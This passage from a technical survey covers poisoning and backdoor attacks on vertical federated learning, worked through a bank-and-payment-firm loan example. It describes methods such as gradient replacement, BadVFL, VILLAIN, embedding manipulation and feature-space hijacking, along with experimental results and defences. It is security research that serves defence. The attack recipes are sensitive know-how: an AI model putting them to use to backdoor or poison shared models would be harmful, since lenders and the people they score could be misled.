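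For the replay attack, the firm selects the embeddings that the surrogate most confidently places in the target class. For the generation attack, the firm starts from one of these embeddings, adds r, and adjusts the result until the surrogate's loss for the target class falls below a chosen limit. Because the firm owns the surrogate, it can calculate exact gradients without querying the bank's system.

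The surrogate has no information about the bank's data, so the firm can't tell how strongly those data will count against the target class. The firm can only make its own signal for that class as strong as possible, which may not be enough.

### How the experiments worked

Qiu and colleagues used eight public datasets. Most tests had two parties.

| Dataset | Records | Classes | How the parties divided the features |
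|---|---|---|---|
| BANK (company bankruptcies) | 6,819 | 2 | By column, 95 in total |
| Criteo (advertising clicks) | 100,000 | 2 | By column |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50,000 | 2 | By proportion of words |
| Android apps | 20,000 | 2 | Descriptions to one party, permission data to the other |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 10 | By cutting each image vertically |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 10 | By cutting each image vertically |
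| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 60,000 | 100 | By cutting each image vertically |
| FER (facial expressions) | 35,887 | Several | By cutting each image vertically |

The attacker's share of the features ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. In attacks that used known labels, the attacker knew 1 per cent of them. For CIFAR-10 this meant 50 images of the target class, or 500 images across all ten classes. The models trained for ten passes through the data, and poisoning began after the fifth. For each dataset, the attacker always tried to change one fixed class into another, such as bankrupt companies into solvent ones or aeroplanes into cars. Each reported success rate is the average for ten prepared embeddings.

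Two simpler attacks served as comparisons. The *scale attack* multiplies the embedding of a random record from the target class, for example by ten, much as the triggerless attack multiplies an average embedding. The *poison attack* only adds r.

The paper gives no success rate for untouched records, but the poison attack's rate is a rough substitute. On one version of the Android task, that attack succeeded 0.93 per cent of the time. The two classes were balanced, so about half of all test records already belonged to the target class. The researchers must therefore have counted only records from the class under attack, and an easy baseline does not explain the high rates below.

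The preparation of the business data is more concerning. For BANK, Criteo and the Android apps, the researchers oversampled the rarer class to balance the classes before splitting the records into training and test sets. If the oversampling copied records, the same record could appear in both sets, and some of the attacks would target cases the model was trained on.

### Results for each kind of knowledge

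The table summarises the generation attack. "Share" means the attacker's feature share.

| What the attacker knows | Two-class tasks | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | FER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posteriors only | Nearly 99% success above a 30% share | Nearly 60% on CIFAR-10 at a 50% share, higher above that | 99% only at a 90% share |
| Posteriors and labels of the target class | Over 99% on BANK at a 10% share | Over 90% on CIFAR-10 at a 50% share, 85% on MNIST at 30% | No figure in the text |
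| Labels of every class, no posteriors | Still effective at a 30% share | Effective above a 50% share | Effective above a 50% share |

With *posteriors only*, the attacker trains honestly and cheats only at prediction time. Replay and scaling worked once the attacker held more than half the features. Replay was more consistent on two-class tasks, especially Criteo, while scaling did better on tasks with more classes. Qiu and colleagues suggest that with many classes, a feature typical of one class may also matter for another, so a replayed embedding can lead the model to predict a third class instead of the intended one.

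They offer two explanations for the weaker results on images. One is that a party with half a photograph may have only part of the object, whereas a party with half the columns of a table still has complete attributes. The other is that the joint model was right only about 60 per cent of the time on FER, so even a genuine embedding from the target class often did not make the model predict that class.

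An attacker who has labels of the target class can add the poisoning phase. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker held 50 per cent of the features, poisoning raised the success rate of the generation attack from nearly 60 to over 90 per cent, and that of the replay attack from 30 to 47 per cent. The random pattern had little effect on its own, except on Criteo and IMDB when the attacker held over half the features. Adding the pattern to more records raised the success rate only slowly. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker held 30 per cent of the features, marking 9 per cent of the target class instead of 1 per cent raised the poison attack's success rate from almost zero to just over 10 per cent.

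Qiu and colleagues give two success rates for an attacker with only 10 per cent of the features. They report close to 90 per cent in the abstract, for an unnamed two-class task, and over 99 per cent in the section on defences, for the generation attack on BANK. The rates may come from different datasets, but the authors don't explain the difference. Either rate would be remarkable for an attacker with nine or ten of BANK's 95 columns.

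An attacker with labels but no posteriors did worse, though the text gives no exact rates. But this is the only one of the three cases that the loan threat model allows, and the attacker on CIFAR-10 had 50 known labels per class, which is the threat model's limit. The bank should therefore be concerned about a firm with a third of the features in a two-class system, even if the firm never sees a prediction.

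The generation attack needs little computing power. On BANK it took about four seconds, compared with one for replay, and on CIFAR-10 it took 42 seconds, compared with 40. With a 30 per cent share, 100 iterations were enough for almost complete success on BANK, while results on CIFAR-10 kept improving up to about 500 iterations.

### Parties, classes and types of data

Qiu and colleagues found that the attacks became more successful on BANK and CIFAR-10 as more parties joined. They fixed the attacker's share of the features at 10 per cent and gave each new party another 10 per cent, taken from the label holder. The label holder therefore had 80 per cent of the features with three parties and 10 per cent with ten.

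Pang and colleagues found the opposite, but in their experiment, adding parties reduced the attacker's portion. Here the attacker's portion stayed the same while its strongest opponent became weaker. A bank that adds partners will therefore not be safer if it gives up its own influence to make room for them.

More classes made the attacks harder. On CIFAR-100, the attacks worked when the attacker held at least 70 per cent of the features, but success rates fell when it held less. The smaller poisoning budget may explain part of the decline. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so 1 per cent of the target class is five images, compared with 50 for CIFAR-10.

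The generation attack's success rate varied greatly with the choice of classes. The researchers ran it on all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with a 30 per cent share. The table shows some of the success rates in per cent.

| Classes | First changed into second | Second changed into first |
|---|---|---|
| Horse, deer | 87.2 | 50.8 |
| Ship, car | 79.0 | 40.9 |
| Dog, cat | 70.5 | 49.9 |
| Aeroplane, car | 56.7 | 12.0 |
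| Aeroplane, truck | 5.6 | 55.4 |
| Horse, car | 0.01 | 8.3 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the attack works best when both classes are animals or both are vehicles, but this is at most a tendency. Changing predictions from aeroplane to truck rarely worked, while changing them from truck to aeroplane worked more than half the time. When an attack missed its target, the prediction often changed to some other class. For example, an embedding built to make the model classify dogs as cats made it classify some of them as deer. Causing any wrong prediction is therefore easier than causing a specific one.

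The other CIFAR-10 figures all came from turning aeroplanes into cars, which was easier than most changes. In this test it succeeded 56.7 per cent of the time, compared with an average of about 21 per cent over the 90 pairs, and only nine pairs scored higher. An attacker who wanted a different change would probably fall well short of the 90 per cent reported at a 50 per cent share.

The test with Android apps comes closest to a real partnership, because the two parties held different kinds of information. One had the apps' written descriptions, and the other had data such as the number of permissions each app requested. The attacker saw the model's predicted class probabilities and knew some labels of the target class.

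| Data held by the attacker | Poison (%) | Scale (%) | Replay (%) | Generation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission data | 0.93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Descriptions | 15.02 | 11.23 | 22.05 | 100 |

The permission data matter more for classifying the apps. A party that held them could succeed by copying or enlarging any suitable embedding. A party that held the descriptions succeeded just as often, but only with the generation attack. A party with less informative data therefore can't rely on simple attacks, but it may still succeed if it can query the model hundreds of times.

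### Normalisation and dropout

Qiu and colleagues tested two defences against an attacker that saw posteriors and had poisoned the training. One, *normalisation*, rescales each party's embedding before it reaches the top model. A common form subtracts the average of the embedding's numbers from each number, then divides by their standard deviation. This turns both (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so multiplying an embedding by ten doesn't change what the top model receives.

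When the attacker held 10 per cent of the features in BANK, normalisation cut the generation attack's success rate from over 99 per cent to 30 per cent. When the attacker held 30 per cent of the features in MNIST, the rate fell from 85 per cent to zero, and the success rates of the replay and scaling attacks fell similarly. Once the attacker held more than half the features, the attacks worked about as well as they did without normalisation.

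Qiu and colleagues attribute the protection to the slope estimates, which become unreliable when the system transforms every altered embedding. The limit on size probably matters too, because a party with little weight can no longer compensate by sending larger numbers. A firm can still send a typical embedding of the target class, which may be enough to hijack the prediction if the firm holds most of the features. The researchers also suggest that an attacker could get around normalisation by building the embedding on a separate model or by searching by trial and error without slopes, but they tested neither method.

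Normalisation requires embeddings with several numbers. In the summed credit model, the firm sends only one number, so subtracting the average would always leave zero. The bank would have to clip the number instead.

*Dropout* sets randomly chosen values inside the top model to zero, which makes the model less likely to memorise a particular pattern. Qiu and colleagues varied the probability of zeroing a value from 0.1 to 0.9 and gave the attacker 30 per cent of the features. On BANK and Criteo, dropout made little difference to the attacks, and at 0.9 the replay and scaling attacks worked better. The researchers suspect that heavy dropout also weakened the honest party's features, which gave the attacker relatively more influence.

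On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FER, dropout did not affect the replay and scaling attacks. It almost stopped the generation attack, but this was not real protection, because main-task accuracy fell rapidly as the dropout probability rose. The model ended up close to guessing, so it did not reliably produce the attacker's chosen answer either.

According to the abstract, the defences usually made the joint model less accurate, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for either defence. A bank would have to measure how much accuracy its own model loses with normalisation before deciding whether the protection is worth it.

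### How realistic the assumptions are

The strongest results depend on access to posteriors. In the system Qiu and colleagues describe, a neutral server runs the top model and sends the posteriors to the party with the labels. Zhao and colleagues argue that such access conflicts with the basic design of VFL.

Qiu and colleagues cite the data valuation method in *Interpret Federated Learning with Shapley Values* (Wang, 2019) as a reason for sharing posteriors, but the method does not require sharing them, because the party with the labels stores all the predictions and calculates each contribution itself. Like the reward formula for the credit model, the method replaces a party's data with typical values and measures how the predictions change.

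The generation attack would be hard to hide, even for a firm that legitimately sees posteriors. The firm would need 600 predictions for customers the model already rates as likely to default, and would have to send a slightly different embedding each time. A bank could notice repeated requests for the same people, or refuse to score anyone twice in a week. Replay needs only the posteriors from normal business, so it is the more practical attack despite its lower success rates.

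According to He and Chang, passive parties cannot obtain true labels. This objection is weak for a loan model, where a passive party can collude with borrowers to learn their labels.

A second weakness is the artificial division of the features. Wu, Hou and He (2023) argue in *VertiBench* that arbitrary splits of a single dataset represent only some of the situations found in practice. An even split tends to give the parties strongly correlated features, like the two halves of a photograph, whereas the parties in the real VFL datasets they examined had weakly correlated features. It isn't clear whether the stronger correlation makes the published success rates too high or too low, because correlated features could help an honest party contradict the attacker but also allow the top model to rely on either party. It seems clear that the rates don't carry over from one system to another. When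 Zhao and colleagues re-tested the attack on five realistic datasets, its success rate ranged from 8 to 96 per cent.

The third assumption is that a party's contribution is proportional to the number of features it owns, a claim for which Qiu and colleagues cite Wang. Wang's experiments used census data with three and then five of the twelve features on the passive side. They show how to measure the combined importance of those features, but not that it grows in proportion to their number.

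*VertiBench* does contain a proof of proportionality, but only for averages. If a random process hands out the features, and a parameter αᵢ governs how many party i tends to receive, then the party's expected importance Zᵢ satisfies

E[Zᵢ] ∝ αᵢ

A single split can be far from this average. Suppose one of 95 columns carries 30 per cent of the total importance and the others share the rest equally. A firm that receives ten columns at random has about one chance in ten of getting the important one. It would hold 37 per cent of the importance if it did and 7 per cent if it did not, although the average over all splits is still close to 10 per cent.

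The feature share also has no effect on how much the attacker can send. Each party in the experiments contributed 16 numbers, so in a two-party system even an attacker with 10 per cent of the features supplied half of the top model's input. Qiu and colleagues do not say which columns of BANK their attacker held, and the success rate of over 99 per cent at a 10 per cent share could mean that it held especially predictive ones.

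## Finding out what a party can plant during training

The random pattern that Qiu and colleagues' attacker added during training rarely changed a prediction on its own. It mostly made a later search easier. A backdoor attacker wants a trigger that needs no search and works even if the bank's data support a different prediction.

Attackers who control their own training data can plant a backdoor by changing labels. For example, they can add a small white square to some photographs of dogs and relabel them as cats, so that the model learns to associate the square with cats. A passive party can't do this because the active party keeps the labels. The firm can add a trigger to a customer's record, but the bank will still train on a label that reflects what the customer did.

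Adding the trigger to random records does not work. Suppose 90 per cent of the bank's 30,000 training customers repaid, and the firm adds the trigger to the records of 300 customers chosen at random. About 270 of them will have repaid, the same proportion as among the rest, so the trigger gives the top model no information about repayment. If the firm instead chooses 300 customers who all repaid, the trigger becomes a perfect sign of repayment in the training data.

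Most attacks therefore have three stages. The attacker finds records that already have the target label, chooses a signal (the trigger) to add to them, and gets the top model to associate the trigger with the label. Researchers call these attacks *clean-label* because every label stays correct. The last stage is hard because reliable borrowers usually have good payment histories, so the top model can predict repayment from those histories without using the trigger.

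### Gradient replacement

Liu, Yi and Chen get around the missing labels with gradient replacement, the attack that also works on encrypted gradients. The attacker stores the gradient of its one known target record, g_rec. For every record that carries the trigger, it updates its bottom model with

γ · g_rec · (∂z₂/∂θ₂)

where γ is an amplification factor. The bottom model learns to treat triggered records like the known one.

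In the summed credit model, the trigger could be a feature that equals 1 for a few customers and starts with a weight of 0. Customer 17 has the trigger and defaulted, so the bank sends a gradient of 0.6. With a step size of 0.1, an honest firm would lower the trigger's weight by 0.06. The attacker instead takes the gradient of customer 42, who repaid, and multiplies it by ten. This changes it from −0.3 to −3, so the weight rises by 0.3. Ten such updates would bring the weight to 3. For the applicant whom the bank rates at −1.2 and the firm at +0.5, the trigger would then raise the repayment probability from 0.33 to 0.91.

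A trainable top model can undo this by learning that altered embeddings like customer 17's mean default. To prevent that, the attacker sends random numbers for the triggered records during training, as in the encrypted version. In the experiments their variance was only 10⁻⁶, so the top model received values close to zero. The attacker still computes the real embedding privately and trains its bottom model on it. At prediction time it sends the real embedding, which should by then resemble those of the target class.

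The experiments had two passive parties, one of them malicious, and an active party that held only labels.

| | MNIST | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's features | Lower 14 rows of each digit | 1,000 text features |
| Other passive party's features | Upper 14 rows | 634 image features |
| Trigger | Four white pixels near the bottom right corner | The last text feature equals 1 |
| Triggered training records | 600 of 60,000 | 152 of 60,000 |
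| Triggered test records | 100 of 10,000 | 102 of 40,000 |
| Main-task accuracy, fixed top model | 95.7% | 88.5% |
| Main-task accuracy, trainable top model | 97.1% | 88.7% |

The NUS-WIDE trigger occurs naturally in the data, so the attacker didn't have to alter any records. The attacker wanted the model to predict "buildings" for pictures with the trigger. Of the 152 triggered training pictures, 125 showed animals and three showed buildings. None of the triggered test pictures belonged to the "buildings" class, so a high success rate could not come from correct predictions.

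With a fixed top model, the backdoor worked on both datasets while main-task accuracy stayed high. Liu, Yi and Chen set γ to ten and show the success rates only as curves. The bank would be unlikely to notice such a backdoor by testing the model on held-out records, because few of them carry the trigger.

The researchers then tested several defences. One was a trainable top model, which joined the parties' outputs and passed them through an extra layer of 32 nodes. This stopped the backdoor on MNIST but not on NUS-WIDE, and the paper does not explain the difference. In NUS-WIDE, the attacker's text tags may describe the pictures better than the image features do, in which case the top model would rely heavily on the attacker. The two halves of an MNIST digit are probably closer to equally informative.

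On NUS-WIDE, adding random noise with a variance above 0.05 to the gradients clearly weakened the backdoor, but it also reduced main-task accuracy. Clipping was less effective than noise.

*Gradient sparsification* did better, weakening the backdoor without reducing main-task accuracy. The active party sends only the largest gradient values and adds the rest to later gradients until they are large enough to send. This may work because the gradient the firm copies is often small. Once the model gives customer 42 a repayment probability of 0.99, the gradient is only −0.01, and the bank may hold it back. The firm would then copy a zero, and multiplying it by the amplification factor would still give zero.

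### Making the trigger the only clue

*Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) re-tested gradient replacement and found it unreliable. The paper's new attack, BadVFL, did much better. The table shows the paper's results in per cent, for two parties and a single-layer top model.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Gradient replacement, success | Gradient replacement, accuracy | BadVFL, success | BadVFL, accuracy |
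|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.0 | 44.1 | 77.1 | 95.0 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet | 79.6 | 19.2 | 73.0 | 93.2 | 79.5 |
| Breast-tissue images | 91.9 | 98.9 | 88.5 | 99.1 | 89.5 |
| IMDB film reviews | 85.6 | 52.0 | 82.0 | 99.0 | 85.0 |

The 52 per cent on IMDB may mean that gradient replacement had no effect. The dataset has two classes, and Xuan and colleagues averaged the results from targeting each one. If they counted reviews that already belonged to the target class, a model without a backdoor would average 50 per cent.

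They attribute the loss of accuracy to the random vectors. They also found that the attack's success depended strongly on which known record the attacker used. This fits the arithmetic above, since a record the model already predicts well provides almost no gradient to copy.

BadVFL also starts from one known record of the target class. To find more, the attacker replaces the features of five other records in each batch with those of the known record and compares the directions of the returned gradients. If the cosine similarity for one of the five exceeds 0.6, the attacker assumes that record has the target label.

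The attacker then removes the other patterns in its data that could predict that label. In the loan example, the firm takes some customers who repaid, replaces each one's payment history with that of a random customer, and adds the trigger. In the firm's data, these records now have only the trigger in common, so the top model has to use the trigger or the bank's own features to predict repayment.

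This replacement accounts for much of the attack's success. When the attacker added the trigger without replacing the other features, the success rate fell from 95 to 46 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 99 to 63 per cent on IMDB. The success rate also declined when the attacker poisoned more than about 3 per cent of the ImageNet training data. Xuan and colleagues attribute this decline to the large number of misleading features, which lead the top model to depend on the other party instead.

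BadVFL was weaker with deeper top models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because the extra depth made it harder to identify the target class from gradients. The attack worked despite gradient compression, which sets small gradient values to zero, on every dataset but ImageNet. On ImageNet, compression stopped the backdoor but greatly reduced the model's accuracy. The good result Liu, Yi and Chen got with sparsification therefore doesn't hold for attacks in general.

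### Adding the trigger to the embedding

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VILLAIN*, place the trigger in the embedding. Their attacker knows one record of the target class and finds others by swapping embeddings, the method that later failed with a non-linear top model in He and Chang's tests. It then picks the positions in the embedding that vary most between records and adds

E = β · (+δ, +δ, −δ, −δ, …)

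at those positions. Here δ is the average standard deviation of the numbers at these positions, and β controls the trigger's strength. With β at 0.4, the value used in the experiments, and δ at 0.5, each number changes by 0.2. An embedding of (1.1, 0.3, −0.6, 0.9) becomes (1.3, 0.5, −0.8, 0.7).

Each change is smaller than the normal variation at its position, so Bai and colleagues expect the active party to have difficulty noticing it. Zhao and colleagues point out that the combined changes can still produce embeddings unlike any normal one.

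During training, the attacker leaves out random parts of the trigger and multiplies its strength by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.2. This keeps the top model from memorising one exact pattern, so the full trigger works more reliably later. The attacker also raises its learning rate before planting the backdoor, for the same reason as in Fu and colleagues' active attack. It then lowers the rate during the attack.

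In tests with two parties, the attacker poisoned 1 per cent of the training records. The attack's success rate was 98.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, 92.8 per cent on ImageNette and 97.8 per cent on a bank-marketing dataset. On Give-Me-Some-Credit, the dataset closest to the loan example, it was 100 per cent. Main-task accuracy changed little.

Trigger design mattered more than label accuracy. The table compares attacks on CIFAR-10 using two sources of labels and two triggers. The simple trigger overwrites part of the embedding with a fixed pattern, while the other is randomised and added to the embedding.

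| Source of labels | Correct among records chosen (%) | Success, simple trigger (%) | Success, added trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive model completion (Fu and colleagues) | 68.1 | 13.6 | 79.0 |
| Embedding swapping | 96.1 | 23.7 | 98.7 |

Better labels raised the simple trigger's success rate by only ten percentage points, while the better trigger raised it by 65 points or more. The two triggers differ in both pattern and randomisation, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

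The attack weakened as the number of parties grew. On CIFAR-10, it was as successful with four parties as with two, but its success rate fell to 66 per cent with eight and 24 per cent with 16. On Give-Me-Some-Credit, its success rate was 66 per cent with six parties. Label inference also became less accurate, so these figures don't show how much of the decline came from the attacker's smaller influence and how much from its poorer choice of records.

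### Substituting another class's data

The attack in *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) shares its name with Xuan and colleagues' attack but works differently. The attacker estimates the training labels much as in model completion, by training a classifier on its embeddings of a small labelled dataset, such as 40 images for CIFAR-10.

The attacker then chooses a source class and a target class, which in the loan example are "defaulted" and "repaid". For some customers who repaid, the firm submits the data of customers who defaulted, with the trigger added. The bank trains on the correct label, "repaid", but pairs it with a defaulter's payment history. This has almost the same effect as changing the defaulter's label.

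For images, the attacker uses its classifier to find the area where small changes affect the prediction most, and puts the trigger there. On CIFAR-10, this raised the attack's success rate from 62 per cent with random placement to 85 per cent. Choosing two classes with already similar embeddings, such as dogs and cats, raised it to 89 per cent. Main-task accuracy fell from 81 per cent without an attack to 77 and 76 per cent.

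On Criteo, the advertising dataset, the attack succeeded 79 per cent of the time and reduced accuracy from 71 to 67 per cent. The trigger set half of the attacker's numerical features to a value outside their normal range. Anyone who could inspect the data would notice this, but the active party sees only embeddings.

The attack's success also depends on when the attacker starts planting the backdoor. The attacker has to wait until its bottom model produces embeddings good enough to infer labels, but it also needs enough remaining training time to plant the backdoor. In 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, starting after 60 rounds gave the 85 per cent success rate, compared with 35 per cent when starting after 10 rounds and 37 per cent when starting after 90.

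These figures come from a poisoning budget of 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in the two attacks above, but the papers measure the budget differently. Naseri and colleagues measure it as a share of the target class, while Xuan and colleagues measure it as a share of all training records. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, with 5,000 in each class, so both attackers altered 500 images, which is 10 per cent of one class or 1 per cent of the whole training set.

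### Comparing the attacks

The table summarises the four attacks with results for two parties on CIFAR-10. The figure for gradient replacement comes from Xuan and colleagues' re-test.

| Attack | Labels the attacker must know | How it finds more target records | Where the trigger goes | How it makes the trigger matter | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient replacement | One target record | It doesn't | Raw features | Copies the known record's gradient | 44 |
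| BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues) | One target record | Direction of gradients | Raw features | Replaces the other features with random customers' data | 95 |
| VILLAIN | One target record | Size of gradients after swapping embeddings | Embedding | Changes the most variable numbers, with random variations | 99 |
| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | A small labelled set | Classifier trained on its own embeddings | Raw features | Substitutes data from the source class | 85–89 |

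Readers can't rank the attacks by success rate, because the models and training settings differ between papers. For example, Xuan and colleagues used a top model with one layer, while Bai and colleagues used one with three layers.

The loan threat model allows all four attacks. If the bank encrypts the gradients, the firm loses the signals that VILLAIN and the attack by Xuan and colleagues use to find target records. Gradient replacement still works, and Naseri and colleagues' attacker can still infer labels from its own embeddings.

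The firm may not need label inference if it already knows the outcomes of the 50 borrowers. Those 50 fall well short of a 1 per cent poisoning rate, but poisoning so few records may still do damage. When Naseri and colleagues cut the poisoned share of the target class from 10 to 1 per cent (about 50 images in CIFAR-10), the attack still succeeded 61 per cent of the time.

*Label-free* attacks require the attacker to know even less. One of these, LFBA, groups records by their gradients and doesn't assume any correctly labelled examples. Zhao and colleagues still classify it as needing to identify the target class. An attacker that can group customers but can't tell which group repaid could plant a working backdoor without knowing what it does. In the loan system, the attacker could find out by adding the trigger to the records of a few colluding applicants and asking them whether the bank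 approved their loans.

Two attacks from November 2025, LMP and PMP, need no label inference because the attacker must know several records of the target class from the start. The attacker puts the trigger in the embedding and can use a different trigger for each target class. Zhao and colleagues found that neither attack limits how unusual the altered embeddings may look. When they re-tested both attacks on CIFAR-10, LMP succeeded 92 per cent of the time and PMP 50 per cent.

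### Why embedding triggers are stronger

A trigger in the raw features has to pass through the bottom model, which may weaken or ignore it, before it reaches the top model. Suppose the firm's model gives a weight of 0.25 to the number of bills a customer paid on time last year. The number of bills cannot exceed 12, so it can contribute at most 3 to the firm's output. If the firm writes directly to the embedding, it can send 5.95.

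The bottom model also changes during training. A white square in a photograph may produce one pattern in the embedding in the tenth round and another in the fiftieth, so the top model has to learn a signal that keeps changing. A trigger that the attacker adds to the embedding itself stays the same.

Zhao and colleagues compared both kinds of attack on a satellite-image dataset. Embedding triggers did better than raw-feature triggers both with two parties, where the attacker supplied half of the top model's input, and with 16, where it supplied 6.25 per cent. But the attacks also differed in other ways, including how they found target records.

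Bai and colleagues tested raw-feature triggers within their own attack, which gives a fairer comparison. On ImageNette, the smallest trigger succeeded 42 per cent of the time and the largest 99 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for the embedding trigger. On Give-Me-Some-Credit, altering a single feature succeeded 100 per cent of the time. So a raw-feature trigger can be as effective as an embedding trigger if it is large enough or the bottom model responds strongly to it.

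Running the bottom models inside an MPC protocol would therefore not remove the threat. Raw-feature triggers also let the attacking firm behave honestly at prediction time. If the trigger is a particular purchase, an applicant can activate it by buying the item.

### Making the model fail

*Untargeted* or *Byzantine* poisoning is an attack meant only to make the model less accurate. *Breaking Cross-View Associations* (Tasneem, 2026) describes an attack in which one of two parties uses only normal embeddings.

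The attacker uses a small labelled dataset to help group its own records into clusters that each roughly match a class. Whenever training uses a record from one cluster, the attacker instead sends an embedding from the cluster furthest from it.

For the loan model, the firm would send a bad payer's embedding for each good payer and a good payer's embedding for each bad payer. The top model would learn that a high embedding from the firm means default. Once training ended, the firm would send the correct embeddings, and the top model would count an embedding of +0.5 against the applicant instead of in their favor.

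| Dataset | Records in the right cluster (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Accuracy with anomaly detector (%) | Attacks detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.6 | 42.3 | 41.8 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 72.2 | 45.7 | 45.6 | 1.5 |
| UCI-HAR (movement sensors) | 87.1 | 65.6 | 64.7 | 0.7 |

The anomaly detector flags embeddings that differ from normal ones. It found almost nothing because every embedding the attacker sent was a real one from the wrong customer. Clipping gradients did not affect accuracy.

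The choice of clusters made a large difference. On MNIST, accuracy was 89 per cent after swapping individual records at random, 72 per cent after swapping random clusters, and 46 per cent after swapping the most distant clusters. Knowing more labels also helped the attacker. Accuracy was 78 per cent when it knew 0.5 per cent of the labels and 31 per cent when it knew 10 per cent.

The evidence is limited. The paper is three pages long and doesn't give the models' accuracy without an attack, though other two-party models on MNIST reach 96 to 98 per cent. It also reports both 42.3 and 46.0 per cent for what seems to be the same MNIST test. The loss of accuracy on MNIST is large enough that these problems probably don't change the conclusion there. For the movement data, it's unclear how much of the loss the attack caused.

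If the attack works as described, the firm could also control when the model fails. As long as the firm keeps swapping embeddings, the top model receives the kind of input it was trained on, so its accuracy may look normal in a test. The bank could then approve the model and see it fail only when the firm starts sending correct data. This would work best if the clusters form pairs, as they do with two classes.

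### When the active party is malicious

The firm also has to trust the bank, because it can't see the loss behind the gradients it receives. Liu, Yi and Chen note that an active party can plant a backdoor simply by sending the gradient of a backdoor loss, ℓᵇ, in place of the real one:

∂ℓᵇ/∂z₂ instead of ∂ℓ/∂z₂

The bank makes the lending decisions, so it has little reason to plant a backdoor in its own model. It might do so if the firm also uses the predictions, but it has more to gain from learning the firm's data.

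Suppose the bank wants to know how much each customer spends on shopping. A few hundred customers have told it their monthly spending, s, in thousands. For these customers, the bank can send the gradient of

½(z₂ − s)²

which is z₂ − s. If a customer spends 1.2 and the firm's model outputs 0.5, the bank sends −0.7. The firm updates its model and the output moves towards 1.2. After enough rounds, the firm's embeddings estimate the spending of every customer, including those who never told the bank.

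The firm can't recognise the false gradient from its value, because an honest bank would also send −0.7 for a customer who repaid when the model had predicted a 0.3 probability of repayment.

*Feature-space hijacking* uses the same power to recover whole records. The active party can train its own encoder and decoder on similar data from another source. It then sends gradients that make the other party's embeddings resemble those of its encoder, so that its decoder can turn them back into features. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi showed in 2021 that a malicious server could hijack training to infer participants' training data, as well as selected properties of that data. Naseri and colleagues question how practical the attack is, because it completely replaces the task the parties agreed to train. If the firm ever saw the predictions, it would eventually notice that the joint model didn't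 work.

A bank could avoid this by mixing the two gradients:

(1 − λ) · (real gradient) + λ · (hijacking gradient)

A smaller λ would preserve more of the model's accuracy but make the embeddings less revealing. The bank could also hijack only the last few rounds, though it would then need a separate working model for its lending.

A passive party has difficulty detecting the hijacking. If the firm supplied the labels, it could change some of them and check whether the gradients changed too. Unchanged gradients would suggest hijacking. In VFL the bank holds the labels, so the firm can't run this test.

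A firm that knows a few borrowers' outcomes could try another check. Under a single-layer top model, honest gradients for the two classes point in opposite directions. If the gradients within a batch spread in many directions, or two known defaulters receive opposite gradients, the bank may be training for something else. The check would be less reliable with a deeper top model. A small λ could hide the hijacking among normal variations, and encrypted gradients would make the check impossible.

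Some researchers have studied servers that try to plant a backdoor activated by another party's data. Split learning divides a neural network between a client, which holds the data, and a server. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) reports that split learning strongly resisted two attack methods, one using an imitation of the client's model and the other an autoencoder. *Chronic Poisoning* later proposed an attack for a server without access to the client's data or model.

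The resistance to backdoors found in 2023 is little reassurance about VFL, because the server in those experiments had to make the model respond to a trigger in data the server couldn't see. An active party with its own features can put the trigger in those features and change the labels to match.

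## Choosing defences for training and prediction

To defend its model, the bank can limit each party's influence, clean suspicious embeddings before they reach the top model, flag them for someone to examine, or repair a top model that already contains a backdoor. All of these are harder in VFL than in horizontal federated learning because no two parties hold the same information, so the bank has little to compare an embedding with.

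### Why robust averaging does not carry over

In horizontal federated learning, honest participants send similar updates because they all train the same model. Suppose four honest banks send 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 for one parameter, and a dishonest bank sends 9.0. The average is 1.88, but the median is 0.11. A server that uses the median can ignore the dishonest bank without knowing which one it is.

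In VFL the parties send embeddings that describe different things. Suppose the bank's output for an applicant is 1.0, a phone company's is 0.8 and the payment firm's is −2.5, because the applicant missed six bills. Taking the median, 0.8, would discard the missed bills, which are the reason the bank wanted the firm's data. *RVFR* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) gives this lack of redundancy among the parties as the reason VFL is difficult to defend.

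Plain averaging of the parties' embeddings does even worse. *Mixture of Predefined Experts* (Irureta, Azkune and colleagues, 2026) tested it by adding one party that sent only random numbers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.3 to 14.8 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. A model that joined the embeddings into one list lost only about three points, probably because the top model could learn to ignore the noisy positions.

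### The Byzantine generals comparison

Qiu and colleagues present the threat from one malicious party as a case of the Byzantine generals problem, which Lamport, Shostak and Pease described in 1982. In this problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can check it only by exchanging messages. Some of the officers, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be his. With unsigned messages, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the officers are loyal.

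Three officers cannot reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders one lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant claims that the commander told him to retreat. Either the commander or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. The bank has the same difficulty if the payment firm sends +2.5 for an applicant and the phone company sends −2.5, because it cannot tell from the two numbers which company to believe.

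In the Byzantine generals problem, the lieutenants' reports concern a single order, so a contradiction proves that someone lied. In VFL, two companies' data can conflict even when both are honest, since an applicant may pay household bills on time and phone bills late.

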